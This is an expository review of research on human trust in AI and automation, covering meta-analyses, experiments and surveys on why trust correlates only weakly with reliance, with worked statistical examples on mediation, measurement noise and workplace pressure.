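Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, compared human and machine influences on trust before chatbots became common. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) pooled correlations from 16 studies. The average correlation with trust was 0.16 for human-related factors and 0.41 for automation-related factors. Squaring these gives about 3% and 17% of the variance in trust, so the machine's qualities appear to matter much more.

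The effects of human and automation factors are much closer in the experimental results. Here the effect size g is the difference in average trust between groups, measured in standard deviations. Across 30 studies in all, g was 0.49 for human factors and 0.53 for automation factors. For two groups of equal size, these convert to correlations of roughly 0.24 and 0.26.

The two sets of results measure different things. The size of an experimental effect depends on how big a change the researchers made. Comparing an AI that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time should produce a larger effect than comparing 80% with 85%. A correlation depends on how much each factor varies in the sample. If 200 nurses all use the same triage AI, its actual qualities are identical for all of them and can't account for any of the differences in their trust. In a study of 20 different systems,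 those qualities might account for most of the differences. So neither the system nor the person accounts for a fixed share of trust. "Human factors" is also a much wider category than propensity, so the 0.16 isn't an estimate of propensity's effect.

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) did a similar analysis for AI, using 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. Reliability was a significant predictor, but so was anthropomorphism, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of the factors have no bearing on how well the AI performs. They suggest that designers could use the findings to raise or lower trust as needed. This is slightly worrying, because a designer could raise trust in a system without improving it.

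### General trust in AI and trust in financial advice

The meta-analyses examined both disposition and apparent qualities. A more recent study looked at whether one affects trust through the other. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, asked 285 American adults to rate advice on fictional financial decisions, such as whether to buy travel insurance or pay off a credit card before buying a laptop. The advice for each of the eight scenarios came in three styles, with the same facts and recommendation: a neutral AI assistant, a professional financial planner and an online forum. Some participants saw the correct label for the source, some saw a wrong one and some saw none.

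Each participant rated four pieces of advice, for 1,140 ratings in total, and scored each piece from 1 to 7 on ten statements. Seven statements were about particular qualities, including how clear the reasoning was, whether the advice could put the person in the story at financial risk and whether the source seemed knowledgeable. The last three covered overall quality, trust ("I would trust this advice if I were in X's situation") and whether the participant would feel comfortable following the advice, which Kapadia and colleagues call intended reliance. The researchers also measured seven characteristics of each participant, including general trust in AI.

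The researchers assigned styles and labels at random, so the effects on people's evaluations are causal. Advice in the planner's style scored 0.334 standard deviations higher than advice in the AI style on a combination of readability, reasoning and fit, and raised fewer safety concerns. An "expert" label made the source seem 0.225 standard deviations more knowledgeable than no label did. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, a label is a cue that anyone can attach to anything, and here it changed how people judged the source even though the recommendation was the same.

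Researchers cannot randomly assign people's general trust in AI, so this part of the study is correlational. With other characteristics held constant, participants one standard deviation higher in general trust in AI trusted the advice 0.202 standard deviations more. When Kapadia and colleagues added participants' evaluations of the advice, including its overall quality, to the model, the coefficient fell to 0.046, which was not distinguishable from zero in this sample (p = 0.109). For intended reliance, adding these evaluations and trust in the advice lowered the coefficient from 0.227 to 0.053, which was still distinguishable from zero (p = 0.009).

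This is the pattern one would expect from mediation, in which one thing affects another by way of a third. People who generally trust AI would think better of the advice, and would trust it because they thought better of it. In a simple linear model, the total effect is the sum of the direct effect and the indirect effect that goes through the evaluations:

0.202 = 0.046 + 0.156

On this reading, about 77% of the link between general trust in AI and trust in the advice goes through people's evaluations. The other results show part of this route. People with more general trust in AI tended to see the source as more knowledgeable (0.168), perceived knowledge was associated with overall quality (0.489), and overall quality was associated with trust (0.607). Multiplying these three coefficients gives 0.050. Adding the path that goes straight from perceived knowledge to trust (0.168 × 0.109 =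 0.018) brings the total to 0.068, a bit under half of the 0.156. This figure is rough because the coefficients come from models with different sets of predictors.

Mediation would also favour the view that disposition fills gaps in what people know about a system over the view that it sets how trustworthy the system must seem before they trust it. If people inclined to trust AI just needed less convincing, they should have trusted the advice more than others who rated it equally well, but there is little sign that they did.

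But the same numbers could appear without any mediation. "This is high-quality financial advice" and "I would trust this advice" are very similar statements, and participants rated them one after the other. Suppose both ratings just reflect a single overall impression, and neither affects the other. Let each have a correlation of 0.2 with general trust in AI and a correlation of 0.85 with the other (again, invented numbers). The coefficient for general trust in AI, once we control for the quality rating, is then

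(0.2 − 0.2 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.03 / 0.96 ≈ 0.03

In this example, controlling for perceived quality reduces the association between disposition and trust from 0.2 to 0.03, even though perceived quality does not produce trust. Controlling for a variable nearly identical to the outcome will weaken the association between the outcome and almost any other predictor.

Causation could also run the other way, with someone quickly deciding to trust a piece of advice and then rating its reasoning highly because of that decision. Or some people may give high scores to everything, including AI in general. Kapadia and colleagues checked for this by comparing each participant's ratings with that person's own average, and trust still rose and fell with perceived quality. This check isn't possible for general trust in AI, because each participant has only one score for it.

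It is also unclear how specific the 0.202 is to AI. The ratings pool all three styles, and given how the researchers assigned the labels, only about 23% of the ratings were for advice with an AI label. General trust in AI may partly reflect a favourable attitude to advice of any kind.

Kapadia and colleagues say their results do not establish a causal pathway. To test for one, a researcher could first measure people's general trust in AI, then give a random half of them good evidence about how well the advice has worked for others. If disposition mainly fills in missing information, the difference in trust between people who like AI and people who don't should be smaller in the group that got the evidence.

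## How closely do trust and reliance go together?

People who trust an automated system more tend to rely on it more, but the relation is weak. The average correlation was about 0.15 in one review, mostly of older kinds of automation, and 0.26 in a meta-analysis of trust in AI. At those levels, trust accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variance in reliance. Individual studies have found correlations from −0.23 to 0.71. Some of that spread is chance, and some comes from differences in the questions researchers asked about trust and the behaviour they recorded as reliance.

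### A review of 25 correlations

Many researchers measure either trust or reliance and infer the other from it, which would be justified if the two were nearly the same thing. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) checked this by collecting studies that had measured both, and they describe the average correlation across people as "quite low". Patton's dissertation contains an earlier version of the review, which gives the details.

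She searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of its field's main conference for peer-reviewed papers. A paper counted only if it measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance through behaviour, such as turning the automation on or agreeing with it. She left out papers that reported only how accurate people were, because accuracy doesn't show whether someone followed the automation. Ten papers supplied 25 correlations, with a weighted average of 0.15. (The dissertation's discussion gives 0.13 instead. A plain average of the 25 figures is 0.145, and weighting them by sample size gives 0.16, so the discrepancy hardly matters.)

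More importantly, half of the total sample comes from one paper. Chien and colleagues (2020) supplied five of the correlations, two from samples of 360 people and three from samples of 120. The three smaller samples add up to 360, so the same people may have been counted more than once. Without that paper, the weighted average correlation falls to 0.10.

The most extreme correlations, −0.23 and 0.71, come from very small samples of 18 operators in 1992 and six operators in 1996. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.27 for the first and from −0.24 to 0.97 for the second. Both intervals contain 0.15, so both results could reflect the same weak relation.

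Chance doesn't explain everything, though. Chien and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 when the automation did less of the task and 0.09 when it did more. With each correlation based on 360 people, the confidence intervals (0.20 to 0.39 and −0.01 to 0.19) don't overlap.

The average also combines compliance, which is acting on an alarm, with reliance in Meyer's narrow sense, which is doing nothing while the system is silent. Two of the ten papers reported correlations for both. Trust's four correlations with compliance were all negative, from −0.22 to −0.03, and its four with narrow reliance were all positive, from 0.13 to 0.20. In those studies, people who trusted the system more were slightly more willing to do nothing when it was silent, but no more willing to act when it sounded an alarm. The average of the eight correlations is 0.03, which hides this difference.

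The overall average is probably a little too high because it can't include correlations that studies didn't report. For example, Wiczorek and Meyer reported a significant correlation of 0.31 between trust and narrow reliance, but gave no figure for the correlation between trust and compliance, which wasn't significant.

Patton analysed monitoring separately and found that people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.14. The average was −0.31 when she excluded an experiment in which people had to click for extra information instead of glancing at a display. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence for this is thin, because the −0.31 averages only three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and one from a study of six.

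### When the automation gets better

Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that changed how often the automation was right. Greater accuracy raised trust ratings twice as much as it raised reliance. For example, if a hospital's triage AI went from 70% right to 90%, the nurses' trust might rise by 20 points on a 100-point scale and their reliance by 10 percentage points. "Twice" is best read as a rough figure, because a point of trust isn't obviously equal to a point of reliance.

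This result is compatible with the weak correlation across people. Better automation can raise everyone's trust and reliance, even if the more trusting users of any one system rely on it no more than other users do.

It also means that pooling people who used different systems can create a correlation. Suppose half the nurses use a poor AI and half use a good one. The good AI raises average trust by two standard deviations and average reliance by one, but trust and reliance are unrelated among the nurses using each AI. Across all the nurses together, the correlation is

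(2 × 1 / 4) / √[(1 + 2²/4) × (1 + 1²/4)] = 0.5 / √2.5 ≈ 0.32

The figure shows that nurses' trust and reliance both respond to the quality of the system. Without that context, the pooled data could be misread as showing that more trusting nurses rely on AI more.

### A meta-analysis of trust in AI

Patton and Wickens's review covers automation in general. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, a doctoral thesis at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, reports a meta-analysis of trust in AI carried out with Trevor Yu and Shota Kawasaki. They started with 1,107 articles published up to April 2023 and kept 104, which contained 120 studies and 592 effect sizes. They excluded 67 articles that didn't report enough information to calculate a correlation.

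Two of the researchers independently coded the first 30% of the articles, agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.88), and then divided up the rest. They classified each measure of trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour, so that attitude could be correlated with behaviour where a study had measured both. The averages below are corrected for noise in the questionnaires.

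| Correlation between | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust and trust | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| Perceived ability and trust | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Perceived benevolence and trust | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 |
| Perceived integrity and trust | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| Trust and intention | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Trust and behaviour | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.48 |

Trust in an AI is closely tied to whether people think it is capable, and much less to whether they think it means well or has principles. The behaviour category is wider than reliance. It includes following the AI's suggestions, how much people monitor it, and whether they give it sensitive information. Yu defines propensity to trust as a general readiness to trust others, which isn't quite the same as readiness to trust machines.

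If propensity to trust affects behaviour only through trust, these figures imply a correlation between propensity and behaviour of roughly 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.065, which is less than half of one percent of the variance. The same calculation for perceived ability gives 0.70 × 0.26 = 0.18. Even a nurse's opinion of how good the AI is would therefore only weakly predict how often she follows it, unless that opinion also affects her behaviour directly.

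The correlation also varies a lot around its average of 0.26. The confidence interval shows how uncertain that average is, while the credibility interval estimates how much the true correlation varies between settings. The 80% credibility interval runs from −0.09 to 0.61, so trust may not predict behaviour at all in some settings and may predict it fairly well in others. Yu didn't test whether cost or perceived risk explains the difference.

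We can also compare trust with behaviour by checking whether the same factors correlate with both. The AI's performance had an average correlation of 0.28 with trust measured as an attitude and 0.14 with trust measured as behaviour. Patton and Wickens found the same two-to-one ratio in a mostly different set of studies. Older people reported slightly less trust in AI (−0.06) but behaved as if they trusted it slightly more (0.13). Whether an AI or a human did the task had a correlation of 0.07 with reported trust and 0.47 with behaviour. These differences are suggestive at best, because tests for differences between types of measure were not significant for any of these factors, but we wouldn't expect differences this large if attitude and behaviour were interchangeable.

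### Health advice from a language model

The meta-analysis does not cover the generative AI that most people now use, because its literature search ended in April 2023. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, measured trust in and reliance on advice from OpenAI's o3 model. They gave each of 385 people in the UK a description of a patient's symptoms and asked them to choose between seeking emergency care, seeing a doctor within days and waiting for the problem to get better. Participants then saw the AI's advice, chose again, and answered questions about trust.

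Reliance meant switching to the AI's answer, so the analysis included only the 146 people who had first chosen something else. Their reliance had these correlations:

- 0.35 with trust in this piece of advice (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.49);
- −0.19 with distrust of this piece of advice;
- 0.24 with an older, widely used questionnaire about trust in automated systems (0.09 to 0.39);
- 0.07 with propensity to trust technology (−0.10 to 0.23).

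The 0.35 is higher than either average from the reviews, but it may overstate how far trust led people to switch, because participants answered the trust questions after making their final choice. Someone who has just taken the AI's advice is likely to agree with "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", if only to be consistent.

### Fact-checking with an AI

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a higher correlation, 0.425, in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI's verdict on whether the claim was true, how certain the AI was, and the documents behind its verdict. Some participants also got a written explanation. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's prediction or to do more research. They rated their trust in the AI at the end, so the same concern about timing applies. Sun's thesis, *Enhancing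 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this study as a chapter, so the figure there is not a second result.

The overall correlation of 0.425 is hard to reconcile with Warren and colleagues' other results. Within each of the three groups that saw different explanations, the correlation is negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups differ a lot in both average trust and average reliance. But these groups used the AI's prediction at similar rates (52%, 58% and 54%), and the type of explanation had no detectable effect on trust.

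The minus signs are most likely a mistake, since participants who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more and the underlying documents less. But even with the signs reversed, three similar groups with correlations of 0.35, 0.17 and 0.35 should give an overall correlation of about 0.29. It seems safest to treat the correlation as positive and between 0.29 and 0.425.

### An answer with ChatGPT's name on it

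Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, report a correlation of 0.010 between trust and reliance, which looks like strong evidence that trust makes no difference. In their study, 103 people judged whether 30 answers to number problems were correct. The researchers wrote all the answers but labelled half "ChatGPT" and half "Computer". Participants accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labelled "Computer".

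The correlation of 0.010 is between a person's general trust in AI and how much more often that person accepted answers labelled ChatGPT than answers labelled Computer. This differs from a correlation between trust and accepting an AI's answers, because someone who trusts both sources completely and accepts everything would have a difference of zero. Fabio and colleagues warn against concluding that trust has no role, partly because the difference is very hard to measure well.

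### Intentions are easier to predict than behaviour

The meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.40 between trust and intention, and 0.26 between trust and behaviour. The link with intention seems stronger among healthcare workers. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports an average correlation of 0.63 between a favourable attitude to a clinical AI and the intention to use it, and trust explained intention better than the system's expected performance did. The link was much weaker when researchers recorded what clinicians did. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8% of the variance in dermatologists' reliance, a correlation of about 0.24.

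Workload and other pressures can keep people from acting on their intentions. Measuring trust and intention in one questionnaire, as in the survey of Shanghai nurses, can also inflate the link between them.

Trust questions can also come close to asking about intentions, as in Choudhury and colleagues' trust score. The health-advice scale includes the item "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", which may partly explain why that scale predicts behaviour fairly well.

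### Trust in what, exactly?

The correlations in the health-advice study are easier to compare because they come from the same people making the same decision. Reliance correlated most strongly with trust in the particular advice, less strongly with the general questionnaire, and hardly at all with propensity to trust. We would expect this pattern if people decide case by case. Raees and Papangelis similarly treat trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something that varies from one case to the next.

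It is uncertain whether one trust scale predicts reliance better than the other. Their correlations with reliance were 0.35 and 0.24, and the scales had a correlation of 0.67 with each other. A standard test for comparing correlations from the same people gives p ≈ 0.09 for the difference. Propensity to trust is more clearly a poor predictor. Its correlation with reliance was 0.07, close to the 0.065 that the meta-analysis figures imply.

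Two questionnaires about trust in the same kind of system may measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared existing trust scales and found two separate constructs. Patton cites a literature survey that counted more than 30 measures of trust. If one study finds a correlation of 0.1 between trust and reliance and another finds 0.4, they may have measured different attitudes.

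### Differences between people and changes within one person

Nearly all of the correlations so far compare people with one another. They show whether nurses who trust the AI more than their colleagues also rely on it more. Whether a nurse relies on it more in the weeks when she trusts it more is a separate question, and the answer can be the opposite. Suppose three nurses rate their trust from 1 to 10 and have these switch rates over three weeks:

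| Nurse | Trust in weeks 1, 2, 3 | Switch rate in weeks 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| New graduate | 4, 5, 6 | 60%, 65%, 70% |
| Five years' experience | 5, 6, 7 | 50%, 55%, 60% |
| Twenty years' experience | 6, 7, 8 | 40%, 45%, 50% |

For each nurse, reliance goes up by 5 percentage points whenever trust goes up by 1, a perfect positive correlation. But the three nurses' average trust scores are 5, 6 and 7, and their average reliance is 65%, 55% and 45% respectively, a perfect negative correlation. The new graduate has the lowest average trust but relies on the AI most because they need it most.

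Something like this may explain why two results from the early control-room research seem to differ. Lee and Moray's time-series equation accounted for most of the variance in how operators' reliance changed over time. Yet the three correlations that Patton takes from their 1992 paper, which compare 18 operators with one another, are all negative, from −0.23 to −0.17. The samples are too small to rule out chance, but even if the negative correlations are real, they don't contradict the time-series result.

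Averaging can affect the correlation even more. *Adjust for Trust* reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer, far higher than any in the reviews. The researchers grouped all users' interactions by the level of trust reported at the time, calculated the switch rate at each level, and correlated the levels with the rates.

Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% when trust is 0 to 60% when trust is 10, with the same number of decisions at each of the 11 levels. The correlation between trust level and switch rate is then 1, because the 11 points lie on a straight line. Across individual decisions, though, the correlation between trust and switching is only 0.19. Even when trust is 10, there is a 40% chance that the person won't switch, and averaging the decisions at each level hides that uncertainty. The high correlations show that reliance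 rises fairly steadily with trust, but not that we could predict what someone will do from how much they trust the AI.

### Noisy measures

Noisy measures of trust or reliance also make the observed correlation lower than the true one. A nurse might rate her trust as 5 today and 6 tomorrow even though it hasn't changed. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people rather than from this kind of noise. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to how reliable the AI is.

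If the noise is random, it doesn't change how trust and reliance vary together, but it makes each of them more spread out. Dividing the same covariance by larger standard deviations gives a smaller correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the trust measure × reliability of the reliance measure)

If the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5, and the measures have reliabilities of 0.8 for trust and 0.4 for reliance, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28. Because of this reduction, which psychologists call attenuation, trust would seem to account for 8% of the variance in reliance instead of 25%.

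Trust questionnaires usually have several items, so they tend to be fairly reliable. The trust questions in the health-advice study had a reliability of 0.94. Behaviour is often the weaker half, especially when researchers observe only one decision, as they did there. Suppose a single decision has a reliability of 0.1 as a measure of someone's general tendency to rely on an AI. By the standard formula for combining items, eight such decisions have a reliability of

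(8 × 0.1) / (1 + 7 × 0.1) = 0.47

If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5, the measured correlation would be 0.15 with one decision per person and 0.33 with eight. Warren and colleagues observed eight decisions per person, which may be one reason they found a relatively high correlation.

The ChatGPT study is an extreme case, because the questionnaire on trust in AI had a reliability of 0.87 but the difference in acceptance between the two labels had a reliability of only 0.106. Difference scores are often unreliable. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.65, subtracting one from the other removes most of the real differences between people but leaves the noise, so the difference has a reliability of (0.7 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.14.

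For the ChatGPT study, √(0.87 × 0.106) is 0.30, so a true correlation of 0.5 would have appeared as 0.15. Fabio and colleagues calculate that a study of their size had an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of about 0.27. The true correlation would have had to be about 0.89 to produce one that large. Their result is therefore compatible with a strong relation, a weak one or none.

Random noise can only weaken a correlation, but noise that affects both measures can strengthen it. For example, participants who are in a good mood or want to seem consistent may both follow the AI and say they trust it. The correction formula doesn't account for this, so it can't fix the results of studies that ask about trust just after the decision.

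Measurement noise explains only part of why the averages are so low. If the trust questionnaires had a reliability of 0.8 and the measures of reliance 0.4, Patton's average of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.27. Yu had already corrected the 0.26 for noise in the questionnaires, but not in the measures of behaviour. If those had a reliability of 0.4, the true correlation would be 0.26 / √0.4 = 0.41, or 17% of the variance. For a true correlation of 0.7 to show up as 0.15 with a trust questionnaire at 0.8, the measure of reliance would need a reliability of about 0.06, which is almost pure noise. That could happen in a single badly designed study, but it is hard to believe of the average across ten papers. Whether people rely on a system must therefore depend mostly on things other than how much they trust it.

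## Why do people rely on systems they do not trust?

People may rely on an AI they don't trust because they are too busy to do without it, the alternative is worse or doesn't exist, the AI is quicker or more private than asking a person, or an employer tells them to use it. Any of these can increase reliance without changing trust. They weaken the link between trust and reliance if they increase reliance more among people who trust the AI little than among people who trust it a lot.

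Suppose half of a hospital's nurses trust the triage AI and follow it 60% of the time, while the other half distrust it and follow it 30% of the time. For a single decision, the correlation between trust and reliance is half the gap divided by the standard deviation of reliance:

0.15 / √(0.45 × 0.55) = 0.30

If the AI becomes quicker to use and both groups follow it 20 points more often, the correlation is 0.31, almost the same as before. If the hospital instead requires a written reason for every disagreement, and the rates rise to 98% and 95%, the correlation falls to 0.08. Reliance can't exceed 100%, so strong enough pressure to follow the AI will weaken the link between trust and reliance, even if the pressure is meant to apply equally to everyone.

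### Heavy workload

When a task is very hard, Patton suggests, people may have to depend on automation just to keep up, whatever they think of it. Most of the studies she cites found that people depend on automation more as their work gets harder, though a few found the opposite. She also looked for experiments that varied workload and measured both trust and dependence. Only three were usable, and they disagree:

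- Chien and colleagues (2019) found that a higher workload raised trust and compliance with alarms, but lowered reliance in the narrow sense of doing nothing when the system is silent.
- Zhang and Yang (2017) found no change in trust or reliance, although people looked at the automated task less.
- Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that people looked at the automated task less and also trusted the automation less.

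The last result comes closest to showing reliance without trust. But busy people have less time to look at anything, so they may have looked less without deciding to rely on the automation.

In Patton's third experiment, people used the aid more when they had more ships to track, but the link between trust and use didn't weaken. The correlation between the two was −0.21 with 2 ships, 0.16 with 15 and 0.31 with 28 (p ≈ 0.02 for the difference between 2 and 28 ships). Perhaps even people who trusted the aid didn't need it with only 2 ships.

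Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring systems. Automation was available for all four tasks and was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Aviators could turn it on themselves, which the researchers call delegation, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped, which they call compliance. The researchers measured reliance as the time the automation stayed on. The aviators completed a questionnaire on propensity to trust before the trials and one on trust after each trial, and rated their workload during the experiment.

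Aviators with a higher propensity to trust automation reported more trust in the automation they used, but neither measure predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The task mattered much more for delegation. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Workload mattered for compliance. The average workload rating was 20.8 when aviators accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't. They used the 90% reliable automation about as much as the 70% reliable version.

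This is reasonable evidence that busy aviators accept more help, but weak evidence that trust made no difference. A study of 17 people has an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation only if it is about 0.63 or larger, and the average correlations between trust and reliance in the reviews were 0.15 and 0.26. Asking about trust after every trial helps somewhat, but not enough to rule out a link as small as those in the reviews. Ranes and colleagues also didn't test whether trust mattered less when workload was high.

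Greater use of the automation was associated with better scores but not with lower workload ratings. The researchers suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation while it was on. If so, they relied on it in one sense but still checked it, as people might do with a system they only partly trust.

### Students who trust their teachers but ask the AI

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, five women and three men, for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering problems, one from a human source and one from an AI, and thought aloud as they chose. Some explanations were wrong. The students first saw the pairs without labels, then with the correct labels and with the labels swapped, in random order.

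The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, mainly because these people had taught the material before. But they avoided asking them because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They used AI even though they thought it made things up and was bad at maths. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another admitted to using it more than was probably wise, because nobody else would see the mistakes.

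Interviews can show why people do something, but interviews with eight students recruited through class forums and referrals can't show how common these reasons are. The researchers also relied on students' descriptions of their habits rather than recording how often they asked an AI or a teacher. Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently, but their evidence mostly compares AI with human teachers. Even if every student asks AI more often than they ask teachers, those who trust AI most could still use it most.

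The decision rule T − S > c / (B + L) shows how this could happen. Let T be the chance, as the student sees it, that the AI is right, and S the chance that the teaching assistant is. A right answer is worth 100 and a wrong one costs 100. If asking the assistant costs 30 in time and embarrassment and asking the AI costs nothing, then c is −30, and the student should ask the AI if

T − S > −30 / 200 = −0.15

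Convenience and privacy lower the trust a student needs to choose the AI over the assistant. A student who gives the assistant a 0.9 chance of success and the AI 0.8 should therefore ask the AI, even though he trusts the assistant more. A classmate who gives the AI only 0.7 should ask the assistant, so the choice still depends on how much each student trusts the AI.

At 2 a.m. the assistant is asleep, so the AI only has to do better than the student's own guess. If both students would guess right half the time, both should now use the AI. Lack of an alternative is therefore more likely than convenience to weaken the link between trust and reliance, because it can make the AI worth using for nearly everyone.

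### Surveys of use and trust

KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, polled 1,343 US adults, about a third of whom had used AI for health information in the past year. Of these users, 65% said wanting a quick answer was a major reason, 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, 19% couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. For many users, privacy seems to have meant avoiding an awkward conversation rather than protecting data, since 41% had uploaded personal medical information.

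In late 2025, a larger survey by Gallup and West Health asked more than 5,500 US adults about their use of AI for health information and their trust in it. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 34% of people who had used AI for this purpose in the past 30 days distrusted it, 33% trusted it, and 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it.

However, people can consult an AI without relying on it, since they can check or dispute its answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 replies to checkable claims and recommendations in real chatbot conversations. In 28.7% of these replies, the user visibly asked for support for the answer or disputed it.

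Skipping a doctor's visit because of an AI's advice is closer to reliance, and 14% of the recent users in the Gallup survey said they had done so. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the AI's accuracy, so at least 10% of recent users must have skipped a visit without strong trust. They didn't necessarily distrust the advice, because everyone who skipped a visit could belong to the 33% who trusted the AI.

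The same problem is worse when a poll only compares the share of people who use AI with the share who trust it. YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all. These shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of people had used AI and distrusted it, though they may have tried it once and disliked it. Only 23% used it regularly, and 35% trusted it at least a fair amount, so every regular user may have trusted it.

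In 2025, 48.4% of people in Denmark used generative AI, compared with 17.8% in Romania, but *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) found that trust was not higher in Denmark. Digital skills and opportunities to use AI at work may explain the gap in use. This comparison also does not show whether individuals rely on AI they distrust, because the people who trust AI could still be the ones who use it most within each country.

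Trust and use are fairly closely related in the KFF poll. Among people who had used AI for advice about their physical health, 69% trusted it for health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Since 29% of adults were in the first group, the correlation between use and trust is about 0.49. Some of it probably comes from people learning to trust AI by using it. Consulting an AI is also a different behaviour from accepting its advice, so the figure doesn't contradict the much lower averages in the reviews.

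Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found a similar link among 2,002 UK adults. Depending on the topic, the odds of trusting information from language models were 3.3 to 4.5 times higher among people who used the models at least weekly. People still trusted experts more than the models. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose an accessible source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach, as the students did.

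### Instructions from an employer

In a Howdy.com survey of more than 1,000 full-time US workers, reported by HR Dive, three quarters said their workplace expected them to use AI, and one in five felt pressure to use it in situations they were unsure about. Such pressure should raise reliance most among people with little trust, since the others would often have used the AI anyway. It therefore weakens the link between trust and reliance. If nobody can refuse to use the AI, the link disappears, as Hoff and Bashir's condition about freedom of choice implies.

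In practice, workers can often refuse to use AI. One in six in the Howdy.com survey said they sometimes pretend to use it. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. Many people also use AI without being told to. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 65% of European public sector professionals used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

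The employer's requirements also matter. A hospital may require a nurse to open the AI's suggestion but let her enter a different level. Her trust can still affect whether she follows the suggestion, but not whether she opens it.

An employer can also raise trust in an AI by approving it. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of a human resources chatbot, found that employees sometimes trusted the chatbot's answers because the company had approved the platform, not because they had checked them. If approval raises both trust and reliance, comparing companies that have approved an AI with companies that haven't could make the link between trust and reliance look stronger than it is within either group.

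### Trusting a system without using it

People can also trust a system without using it. In the KFF poll, 18% of non-users trusted AI for health information, or about 13% of all adults. Users who didn't say they trusted it made up about 9% of all adults, so trust without use was at least as common as use without trust. However, many of the non-users may not have had a health question.

Others may avoid a system because they have to answer for the result. In the study of the human resources chatbot, one interviewee recalled telling staff, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you," and wondered how anyone could then make them use it. Suppose the triage nurse thinks the AI is right 85% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. With 100 for a right answer, −100 for a wrong one and no other losses, following the AI is worth 70 to her on average and using her own judgement is worth 40. If her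 manager blames her only for mistakes she makes by following the AI, and she counts the blame as a further loss of 250, following it is worth 70 − 0.15 × 250 = 32.5. That is less than 40, so she should use her own judgement, even though she thinks the AI makes half as many mistakes.

Blame can also lead her to follow an AI that she trusts less than herself. Say she thinks the AI is right only 60% of the time, so that following it is worth 20. If her manager blames her only for mistakes she makes on her own, her own judgement is worth 40 − 0.3 × 250 = −35, so she should follow the AI. Blame therefore raises or lowers reliance depending on which mistakes people are blamed for. If it is strong enough to make nearly everyone do the same thing, it also weakens the link between trust and reliance.

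Some people just prefer to decide for themselves. Pal and colleagues cite research in which experts rejected good advice from an AI partly out of concern for their professional identity. This preference lowers reliance at every level of trust, and it weakens the link between trust and reliance if even people who trust the AI hardly ever use it. It is hard to say how common the preference is. University of Georgia's *Using AI at work* describes a Henley Business School survey of 2,900 workers in which 63% sometimes chose not to use available AI tools, but some of them may have distrusted the tools. Fortune (2026) reports that only 9% of workers in the 14-country survey trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions, so distrust could explain much of the bypassing in that survey.

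## Why might trust predict reliance better when acting on the advice is costly?

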